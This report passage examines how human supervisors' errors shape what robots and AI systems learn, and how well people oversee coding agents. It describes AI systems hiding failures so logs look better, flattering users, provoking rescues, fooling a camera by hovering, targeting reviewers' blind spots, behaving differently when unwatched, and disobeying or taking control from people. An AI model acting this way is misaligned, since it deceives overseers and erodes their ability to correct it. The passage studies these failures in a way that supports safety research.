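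No real supervisor judges everything backwards, and Everitt and colleagues do not consider the result surprising. It mainly shows that any guarantee requires an assumption about how the observed rewards relate to the true ones.

### Why a few errors can be enough

Everitt and colleagues show that a robot's regret can be close to the maximum even when the task is easy and only a limited number of situations have wrong rewards. The task is easy in that the robot can reach every situation, stay wherever it likes and find many places with a high true reward.

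Suppose there are ten situations with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the robot knows that at most two are wrong. It settles in the situation with an observed reward of 1. But the true reward there may be 0.1, and the situation that appears to be worth 0.1 may be worth 1. The robot then gets 0.9 less than it could at every step, even though eight of the ten observed rewards are right.

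Treating the rewards only as evidence does not solve this. A robot might avoid the highest reward because it could be wrong and choose the situation with a reward of 0.9, but that reward could be wrong in the same way.

This worst case is more realistic than the mirror world because training steers the policy toward high rewards, whatever their source. A blind spot that covers few situations does little harm until the policy learns to spend its time in them, as the hovering gripper did.

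One partial remedy, called quantilisation, is to choose at random among all situations whose observed reward is above a threshold. If a fraction f of situations have wrong rewards and the task is easy in the sense above, a suitable threshold limits the average regret per step to

1 − (1 − √f)².

This is about 0.06 if one situation in a thousand has a wrong reward, 0.19 if one in a hundred does, and 0.69 if two in ten do. The remedy therefore works best when good situations greatly outnumber misleading ones.

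Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation on a small grid with one tile that gave a false reward of 1 and up to four tiles with a true reward of 0.9. With four good tiles, a standard learning method settled on the false tile and averaged a true reward of about 0.01, while quantilisation averaged 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold. With one good tile, quantilisation averaged only 0.05 to 0.38. The general version of the method needs too much data and computation for practical use.

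### Three observers

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot observes a situation's reward only while it is in that situation. If the observed reward is wrong, the robot has no other observation to check it against. Everitt and colleagues show that a robot can learn the true rewards if it also gets information about each situation while in other situations.

Suppose three cameras judge whether a peg is in its hole, and at most one of them is unreliable.

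| Outcome | True reward | Front camera | Side camera | Top camera | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in the hole | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Peg leaning in the mouth of the hole | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Peg on the table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The majority would be right even if the front camera got every outcome wrong. With only the front and side cameras, the software could not tell which one was mistaken about the leaning peg. In general, if up to q observers may be unreliable, more than 2q observers must judge each outcome so that the reliable ones always outnumber the unreliable ones.

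A single observer is enough if the designers know it is reliable. It could be a switch at the bottom of the hole or any independent success check that covers the whole task.

The theorem shows that learning is possible but doesn't guarantee that it is quick. In the proof, the robot moves at random until it has collected every observer's judgement of every situation. With 100 situations, four actions and journeys that take up to 10 steps on average by the best route, the bound is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps. A robot that explored sensibly would need far fewer.

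Shared blind spots are a more serious problem in practice. If the front and side cameras both miss the gap under a leaning peg, they outvote the top camera, and the guarantee would require five observers. A person who misunderstands the task will also misjudge it from every camera view. Everitt and colleagues apply their result to sensor errors and write that irrational people probably require different assumptions.

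### Judging from a partial view

A supervisor who sees only part of what happened has to guess the rest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models these guesses as a belief B(s | o), the probability the supervisor assigns to a sequence of events s after observing o. The supervisor compares two results by their expected values under this belief, with some random error. Training then raises the apparent value of the policy's behaviour, which may differ from its true value.

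Suppose a software assistant fails to install a program. If it shows the error message, the result is worth −5 to the user. If it hides the message, the result is worth −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. But when the user sees an empty log, they think there is an 80 per cent chance that the assistant did nothing, which is worth 0, and a 20 per cent chance that it hid a failure. The empty log therefore appears to be worth −1.2, so hiding the error looks better than showing it.

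Lang and colleagues consider the case where each sequence of events always produces the same observations. They prove that a policy that maximises apparent value but falls short of the best policy must have at least one of two faults: making its results look better than they are, or accepting worse results to make a good impression. An assistant that hides errors has the first fault, and one that fills the log with needless detail can have the second.

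The software can do better if it has a model of what the supervisor believes. In the example, let a be the value of doing nothing and b the value of a hidden failure. Comparisons with empty logs reveal only the mixture 0.8a + 0.2b. If the software is given the 80 and 20 per cent, and learns b from cases in which the user sees everything, it can calculate a. Without such cases, many combinations of a and b fit the comparisons. Lang and colleagues show that feedback sometimes determines all the values up to a constant, but sometimes leaves enough ambiguity to allow arbitrarily high regret.

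The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that is optimal for the learned reward, whereas real training stops earlier. But partial views are common, because people who use software assistants often don't see the web pages or commands behind an answer. Measuring what users believe about hidden events would be difficult. Checking the outcome may be easier, for example by testing whether the installed program starts.

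### A tolerant supervisor or a late one

Even supervisors who see everything don't always do what they want. Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle, and the supervisor always takes control one second before impact but does nothing if the car turns away earlier.

This log fits a tolerant supervisor, who accepts near misses and reacts instantly when a crash is one second away. It also fits a late supervisor, who dislikes coming within two seconds of a crash but needs a second to react, and does nothing if the car has turned away by then. A car trained for the tolerant supervisor may pass obstacles with 1.5 seconds to spare, which the late supervisor dislikes.

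An engineer could try to distinguish the tolerant supervisor from the late one by making an obstacle appear suddenly, 1.5 seconds ahead. The tolerant supervisor would take over one second before impact, and the late supervisor would take over half a second before. But the late supervisor might react faster to sudden hazards, so a takeover at one second would not show which supervisor it was.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this ambiguity remains even if the software has data on what a person would do in every possible situation. They divide a person into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The software is given only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R).

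For any reward function R, some planner produces the person's policy π. The simplest such planner ignores R and always outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any account of what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to conclude that a robot acting on its best guess could still incur half the greatest possible regret.

### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

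Choosing the simpler of two explanations that fit the data equally well, as scientists often do, gives the wrong answer in the driving example. It favours a tolerant supervisor who reacts instantly, because that explanation doesn't have to describe a delay, even though everyone takes some time to react.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both p and R. With a little extra code, such a program can also produce the behaviour π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Some absurd explanations come close to this minimum because they need only the program for π and a few extra lines. For example, the supervisor might want nothing and take over out of habit, or might want to do exactly what they do, so that every late takeover was intentional.

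We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible explanation of someone's behavior from its opposite. Someone who wants to avoid crashes and is fairly good at it behaves just like someone who wants crashes and is equally bad at causing them. The second explanation is barely longer, because it only reverses the sign of the reward and of the planner's response to it.

A realistic explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, since it has to describe how late the supervisor reacts, to which hazards, and how these reactions change with practice. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. Their proofs also assume a programming language in which steps such as reversing a sign take little code.

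Choosing between explanations that fit the same behaviour requires an assumption about people that does not come from observing their behaviour. The delay labels that Zhu, Meger and Dudek collected can separate lateness from tolerance only with such an assumption, because giving a label is also behaviour.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who stays in a hand against a confident opponent. She may want the money and trust her strong cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. She makes the same choice in both cases, but reaches it by different steps. Similarly, a record of when a driving supervisor first looked at the obstacle might help show whether they were late.

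The absurd explanations pose little practical danger, because nobody training a car would conclude that its supervisor wants crashes. But the tolerant supervisor and the late one are both plausible, and training methods often assume one or the other without testing the assumption. Spencer and colleagues' method assumes that supervisors take over promptly, so it treats a late supervisor as a tolerant one.

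### When disobeying helps

A robot that can work out what a person wants may do better by ignoring some of their orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives one order at a time and decides whether to follow it. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives a poor order. The probability of an order is proportional to e^(Q/β), where Q is the order's value to the person and a higher β means more random orders.

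Suppose one of two actions is worth 2 more than the other. With β = 2, the person orders the better action 73 per cent of the time. A robot that has learned which action is better can choose it every time, and gains about 0.54 more per order than a robot that always obeys. With β = 4, the person orders the better action only 62 per cent of the time, and the gain rises to about 0.76. But the robot then needs more orders to learn which action is better.

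Milli and colleagues prove that an ideal robot of this kind never does worse on average than an obedient one. It obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule this out, because the robot starts by assuming that the person's mistakes are random and that its own list of things people might care about is complete.

The advantage can disappear if the list is incomplete. Suppose a robot carries cups and can move fast or slowly. Moving fast is worth 1 with an empty cup and −2 with a full one, while moving slowly is always worth 0. The person orders correctly every time, and 40 per cent of the cups are full, but the robot has no measure of fullness. In situations that look identical to the robot, 60 per cent of the orders are to move fast and 40 per cent are to move slowly, so it concludes that the person prefers speed and treats the orders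 to move slowly as mistakes. If it always moves fast, it averages −0.2 per trip, whereas an obedient robot would average 0.6.

Irrelevant measures do much less harm than missing ones. If the robot also recorded the colour of each cup, it would learn, given enough orders, that colour doesn't matter. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with extra measures still did better than obedient ones, while robots with missing measures disobeyed too often and could do worse.

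A wrong guess about how random the orders are may not affect how the robot ranks its options. If the robot chooses the preferences that make the orders most likely, doubling β, its guess about that randomness, doubles all the estimated values and leaves their ranking unchanged. This guarantee doesn't hold for a robot that also relies on prior beliefs about what people want. In either case, the theorem covers only random mistakes, so it would not apply to a supervisor who is always late.

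Milli and colleagues also suggest a trial period in which the robot always obeys and checks whether each order, taken alone, would make sense for some set of preferences it knows about. If too many orders don't, its list of measures is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, a trial period of ten orders reduced the harm from missing measures and had little downside when none were missing.

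The check would not detect the problem with the cups, because an order to move fast or slowly is, on its own, consistent with liking or disliking speed. If the person could also order a medium speed, the check would detect it, since no fixed liking or dislike of speed makes medium the best choice.

A robot can pose a risk even when its model of the person is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it can serve an irrational person's preferences better by taking control away from the person or changing how they behave. Their model does not represent a person's interest in deciding for themselves.

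### Corrections that no explanation fits

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm checked each correction as it happened. People pushed the arm to change its path while it carried a cup. If the arm's model included only its height above the table, a push to keep the cup upright could make it learn something false about height.

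To detect this, the software calculates the smallest push that would have had the same effect on everything it knows about. A person who wants the arm lower will push more or less straight down. If the actual push was much stronger than necessary, it was probably meant to change something else. The software's confidence in its interpretation is

k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest sufficient one, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight given to effort. With k and λ set to 1, suppose a push of strength 1 would have been enough. An actual push of 1.1 gives a confidence of about 2.4, while a push of 3, mostly sideways, gives 0.06. The lower the confidence, the less the arm learns from the push.

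Twelve people then corrected a real arm on four tasks. The confidence estimate significantly lowered the arm's regret when people corrected something it had no measure of, and made no significant difference when they corrected something it could measure. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimate. The method stops the arm from learning the wrong thing from a correction, but it does not discover what the person wanted. To learn more, the arm would need a new measure or a way to ask.

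This situation is common because designers can seldom list everything a user might care about. But a missing measure can go undetected when it is related to one the software has. In another test, Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, a distance the arm did not measure. Some of the movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, and from these the software inferred with high confidence that people cared about the laptop. When the movements passed close to the laptop, the software's confidence was low, as it should have been, so varied examples help.

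Clumsiness can cause the opposite mistake. When people showed the arm how to stay close to the table, most lowered it gradually instead of immediately. A single demonstration often left the software uncertain, even though it had a measure of height. A correction can fit badly because the software's list of goals is incomplete or because its model of how people move is wrong, and the software cannot tell which.

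The more goals the software can represent, the more likely one of them is to fit any given correction by accident. Large neural networks may therefore need many varied corrections to reveal a mismatch between the software's assumptions about the supervisor and how the supervisor actually behaves. If the supervisor is always late, the mismatch might never show, because software that assumes prompt takeovers can interpret each late one as tolerance of near misses. The software would then have high confidence in a wrong conclusion.

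## What the cases share, and how far they apply to other learned systems

In these cases, most supervisor errors that did lasting damage were systematic. When supervisors timed or steered their corrections badly, a different training method usually helped. When they misjudged the result, people had to change either the measurement or what the supervisors could see.

| Case | Decision that failed | Kind of error | Entered training? | What the policy did | Independent success check | Repair |
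|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent takeovers (Zhang and colleagues) | When to take over | Mostly random | Yes | Succeeded less often under older methods | Success labels | Estimating a range of outcomes |
| Poor corrections (Teegavarapu and colleagues) | How to steer | Partly random, partly a different strategy | Yes | Learned slowly or not at all under some methods | Yes, in simulation | Treating corrections as hints |
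| Hesitation after takeovers (*ROVE*) | How to steer | Systematic | Yes | Copied the hesitation | Success labels | A penalty where the hesitation ends |
| Late takeovers (Zhu, Meger and Dudek) | When to take over | Systematic | Yes | Ended more runs early | Yes, in tests | Severity labels and learned costs |
| Provoked takeovers (Li and colleagues) | None | A reliable habit of rescuing the car | Yes | Drove to the edge of the road | Yes, in tests | A penalty that depends on disagreement |
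| Tempe crash (NTSB) | When to take over | Frequent lapses, unrelated to the hazard | No evidence that it did | Drove on | None during the drive | A second person, a camera and shorter shifts |
| Hovering gripper (OpenAI) | Whether the task succeeded | Systematic | Yes | Hovered in front of the object | None reported | White lines in the picture |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | Whether an answer was good | Systematic | Probably | Flattered users | None for flattery | Withdrawal and new tests |

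The person supervising Li and colleagues' car was right to steer it back from the edge of the road. The training method caused the problem by giving the car credit for being rescued, so a more careful supervisor would not have prevented it.

We know about these cases because somebody found the fault. If a policy exploited a blind spot that its supervisors and its tests shared, the project would look like a success and nobody would write about the failure. The table therefore can't show how common exploitation is.

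Whether these results apply to software agents, chatbots and other learned systems depends on several conditions that robot laboratories usually meet.

### Failures that show quickly

A person can see a jammed peg within a second or two, but a flaw in a computer program may do no harm until months after someone accepts the program. No one will have taken over during that time, and some training methods treat the lack of a takeover as approval. If a penalty comes later, discounting assigns little of it to a mistake made hundreds of steps earlier.

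Software agents can now take many steps before anyone looks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running programs. A typical turn, from when the agent starts work until it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. A supervisor who returns after 45 minutes has to find any mistake in a long record, and the agent may have done much more work that depends on it.

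### Results that someone can check

Most of the robots that outperformed their supervisors learned from a success label. People can check software in a similar way, by running and testing it. Anthropic notes that this makes coding agents unusually easy to supervise, but that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort.

Without such a check, training has to rely on people's approval of the result. This rewards the policy for looking successful, as happened with the hovering gripper, and a method like HIL-SERL loses the information it uses to recover from poor corrections. Partial checks solve only part of this problem. For example, a program can pass all its tests and still expose customers' data if none of them covers that.

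### Supervisors who judge better than they act

RLIF learned well from supervisors who steered badly, but only if they judged well. Similarly, many people can judge a meal they couldn't cook, but few can judge a long mathematical proof they couldn't write.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates problems that better practice could reduce from problems that would remain in any version of the method. It puts carelessness and partial views, including people's partial view of the gripper, in the first group, and people's inability to judge difficult work in the second, because more time and information may not help. It cites an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

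If this condition fails, the supervisor most often mislabels the hardest examples, where the policy most needs help. The policy can then improve only if it already has information that its supervisor lacks.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether this can happen by letting a small language model stand in for the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They also trained the strong model on correct answers to find out how well it could do, which they call its ceiling. The share of the gap that the student recovered is

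(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

For example, if the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 90 per cent, a student that is right 75 per cent of the time has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its labels came from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80 per cent of the gap when the researchers also rewarded confident predictions, which helps the student keep its own answer when it disagrees with a label. In the example, that would raise the student to 84 per cent.

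The results were poor when the student had to learn which ChatGPT answers people prefer. That task is the closest one tested to how companies train chatbots, so Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work badly for systems that surpass people. No method worked in every setting.

A student that copied all its supervisor's errors would have fitted its training labels perfectly. The students in this experiment probably avoided some of those errors because they already knew much of the task from earlier training. Later theory suggests this protection is limited. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds under which the student still depends on a reasonably accurate supervisor, and warns that too much training on weak labels makes the student fit their errors.

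*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that a student inherits errors when it can represent the pattern behind them, and may filter out the rest. Suppose one supervisor mislabels 10 per cent of examples, all sharing a feature the student can detect, and another mislabels a random 20 per cent. With enough examples, the first supervisor's student learns to be wrong in the same 10 per cent of cases. The second supervisor's student can learn the right answer almost everywhere, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one to learn from.

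Systematic errors remain the main difficulty in recent work. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses supervisors that rely on a misleading cue, such as the background of a photograph, and proposes a remedy for when the student fails to outperform them. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests students that learned human preferences from a weaker model, and warns that improvement on familiar comparisons may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. A company that tested only on familiar comparisons could miss this failure.

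*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on weak labels still usually do worse than those trained on correct ones. It proposes learning which of the supervisor's labels to trust, and describes the result as nearly lossless. If that holds up, the gap in the 2023 experiment comes partly from not separating good labels from bad ones.

The student's earlier training also matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examines reinforcement learning with few examples, noisy rewards or rewards that only approximate correctness. Some models quickly reached a high training reward by memorising answers that their reasoning did not support. More reinforcement learning was unlikely to help these models, but training them on worked examples of reasoning beforehand did help. How well a language model tolerates supervisor error may therefore depend on what it learned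 before the supervisor got involved, and most of the robot policies had learned much less by that point.

None of this shows that a person could safely train a far more capable system. Small models make mistakes because they lack ability, whereas people also get bored, enjoy flattery and share misconceptions. Burns and colleagues add that their strong models were trained on a lot of human writing, which contained good answers to tasks like these. Knowledge that goes beyond anything people have written might be harder to elicit from a system.

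### Mistakes that can be undone

A supervisor can let a robot fail to insert a peg, because someone can put the peg back and the robot can try again. If a failure would injure someone or wipe a company's records, the supervisor has to step in early every time. The training data then contains few unassisted failures, so the critic keeps overestimating the value of mistakes that the supervisor corrected.

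Software meets this condition well because programmers can restore an earlier version of their code. Anthropic estimates that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up only 0.8 per cent of nearly a million actions by agents using its models. The estimate comes from its own model, Claude, which assessed each action in isolation.

Rare irreversible actions can still affect many tasks. If each action had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 actions would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one. The true figure is probably lower because such actions cluster in certain kinds of work. Engineers can let an agent practise on a copy of the real system, but the value of the practice depends on how closely the copy matches the original.

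### Policies without information about the supervisor

The car that provoked takeovers had no information about the person at the wheel, so it could learn only a habit that generally worked on its supervisor. A chatbot reads what its user writes and may also have a profile of that user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that having such a profile makes inappropriate agreement more common.

Two people might each review half of an agent's programs, one always missing database faults and the other always missing web-page faults. If the agent can't tell who will review its work, each kind of fault gets caught half the time. If its inputs reveal the reviewer, training on approval can favour database faults for the first person and web-page faults for the second, so neither person catches them. This can happen whenever the reward depends on the reviewer and the input identifies them.

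Tests without a supervisor exposed the car's habit, but the same ability would weaken such tests. A policy that could tell supervised runs from unsupervised ones might behave well in one kind and badly in the other.

Burns and colleagues raise the related concern that future systems may imitate their supervisors, errors included, more easily than the student models in the experiment did. Those models may have had little information about how a small model makes mistakes, whereas future systems will probably have a detailed representation of human behaviour. The robot studies offer almost no evidence about systems with such a representation.

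### Are robots an easy case or a special one?

Robots are arguably an easy case for human oversight. Supervisors usually see the failure, the task is short, and success is easy to check, such as whether a peg is in its hole. If people still take over late and approve of a gripper that holds nothing, they will probably do no better when the failure is hidden and the task takes weeks. The successes are less likely to carry over, because each relied on something that may be missing elsewhere. HIL-SERL needed good success labels, and LfDI needed people who could say afterwards how bad the situation had become.

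On the other hand, robots are unusual to supervise. A person correcting one has to react within a second or two and steer with a 3D mouse or a headset, whereas someone reading a contract drafted by a chatbot can stop, reread a clause and ask a colleague. The studies are also small. Two people marked Zhang and colleagues' videos and one person supervised each of Li and colleagues' experiments, so unusual supervisors could have affected the results considerably.

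Slow reactions and clumsy steering probably matter little for someone reviewing text, because they come from real-time control and awkward devices. Errors of attention and judgement can occur without either, so they are the most likely to carry over. Robots are harder to oversee in at least one way, because a damaged machine is harder to restore than code.

### How people supervise coding agents

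Coding agents allow a partial test of this, because their supervisors can usually take as long as they like. When Anthropic studied agent autonomy, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could let it approve its own actions. Anthropic found that new users did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

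Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users at the start.

The interruption rate doesn't show how well users supervise. If nobody interrupts by mistake, a rate of 9 per cent could mean that 10 per cent of turns go wrong and users catch nine in ten, or that 30 per cent go wrong and users catch three in ten. Many interruptions also aren't corrections. Users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent in only 32 per cent of interruptions, while 17 per cent came because the agent was slow or doing too much.

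Measuring the share of errors that people catch requires planting errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

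Tiredness and complacency could each explain this decline. Differences between testers could too, because each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them careless. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, which replaces these requests with an automatic classifier. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026.

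The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands it would have blocked in this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5 per cent, well below their overall rate. People and the classifier seem to miss many of the same commands, so together they would have caught only about 90 per cent.

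In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes. Plans may be wrong more often, or people may pay more attention to one substantial decision than to each of many small ones.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Pull requests are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting, or merging, them.

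Human reviewers did not keep up with the pull requests. The share reviewed by any person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

Because the company's total volume grew 3.1 times, these shares don't show how the counts changed. If the shares and the volume start from the same baseline, then for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, people commented on 39 and never reviewed 11. By the end there were 310, of which people commented on about 65 and never reviewed about 99. Reviewers were commenting on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed had grown about ninefold.

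He et al. describe the rates of merging and reverting (undoing a change after it is merged) as stable. But the merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent, so the share of pull requests that went unmerged rose by two thirds. A merge also shows only that a change passed review, and review had become more lenient or automatic. A revert requires someone to notice a fault, so the revert rate, like a count of takeovers, can stay low because people notice few faults.

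The researchers also found no sign that bug fixes followed AI-written changes unusually often within 7 or 14 days. These results are evidence against a sudden fall in quality, as He and colleagues say, but they would not reveal slower problems such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

Elsewhere, the decline in review is uneven. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate for those with it was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Developers who did not own the code had their AI-assisted pull requests approved faster and with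 less scrutiny than core members did.

These studies are evidence that people supervising software miss a great deal even without time pressure, which supports the view that the lapses of attention seen in people supervising robots also occur with other systems. Because none of the studies follows a supervisor's mistake into the training of a later model, they do not show what a policy would learn from those lapses.

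### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon rely on supervisors of this kind. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. Those people must be able to notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, and override or stop the system. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

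Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, similarly describe the supervisor's job as detecting malfunctions or violations of rights and intervening. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) questions the Act's assumption that oversight works, and argues that writers on the subject often do not distinguish oversight from direct control.

The supervisor in Tempe had the means to intervene but was not watching. Article 14 mentions over-reliance but sets no minimum share of faults that a supervisor must catch, so a company could provide a clear display and a stop button without knowing whether anyone would use them in time.

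*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, suggests that software could monitor whether human oversight remains available and effective. A log can record that a person was present and had time to act. But a company would still have to plant faults, as Anthropic did with its testers, to find out whether that person would notice one.
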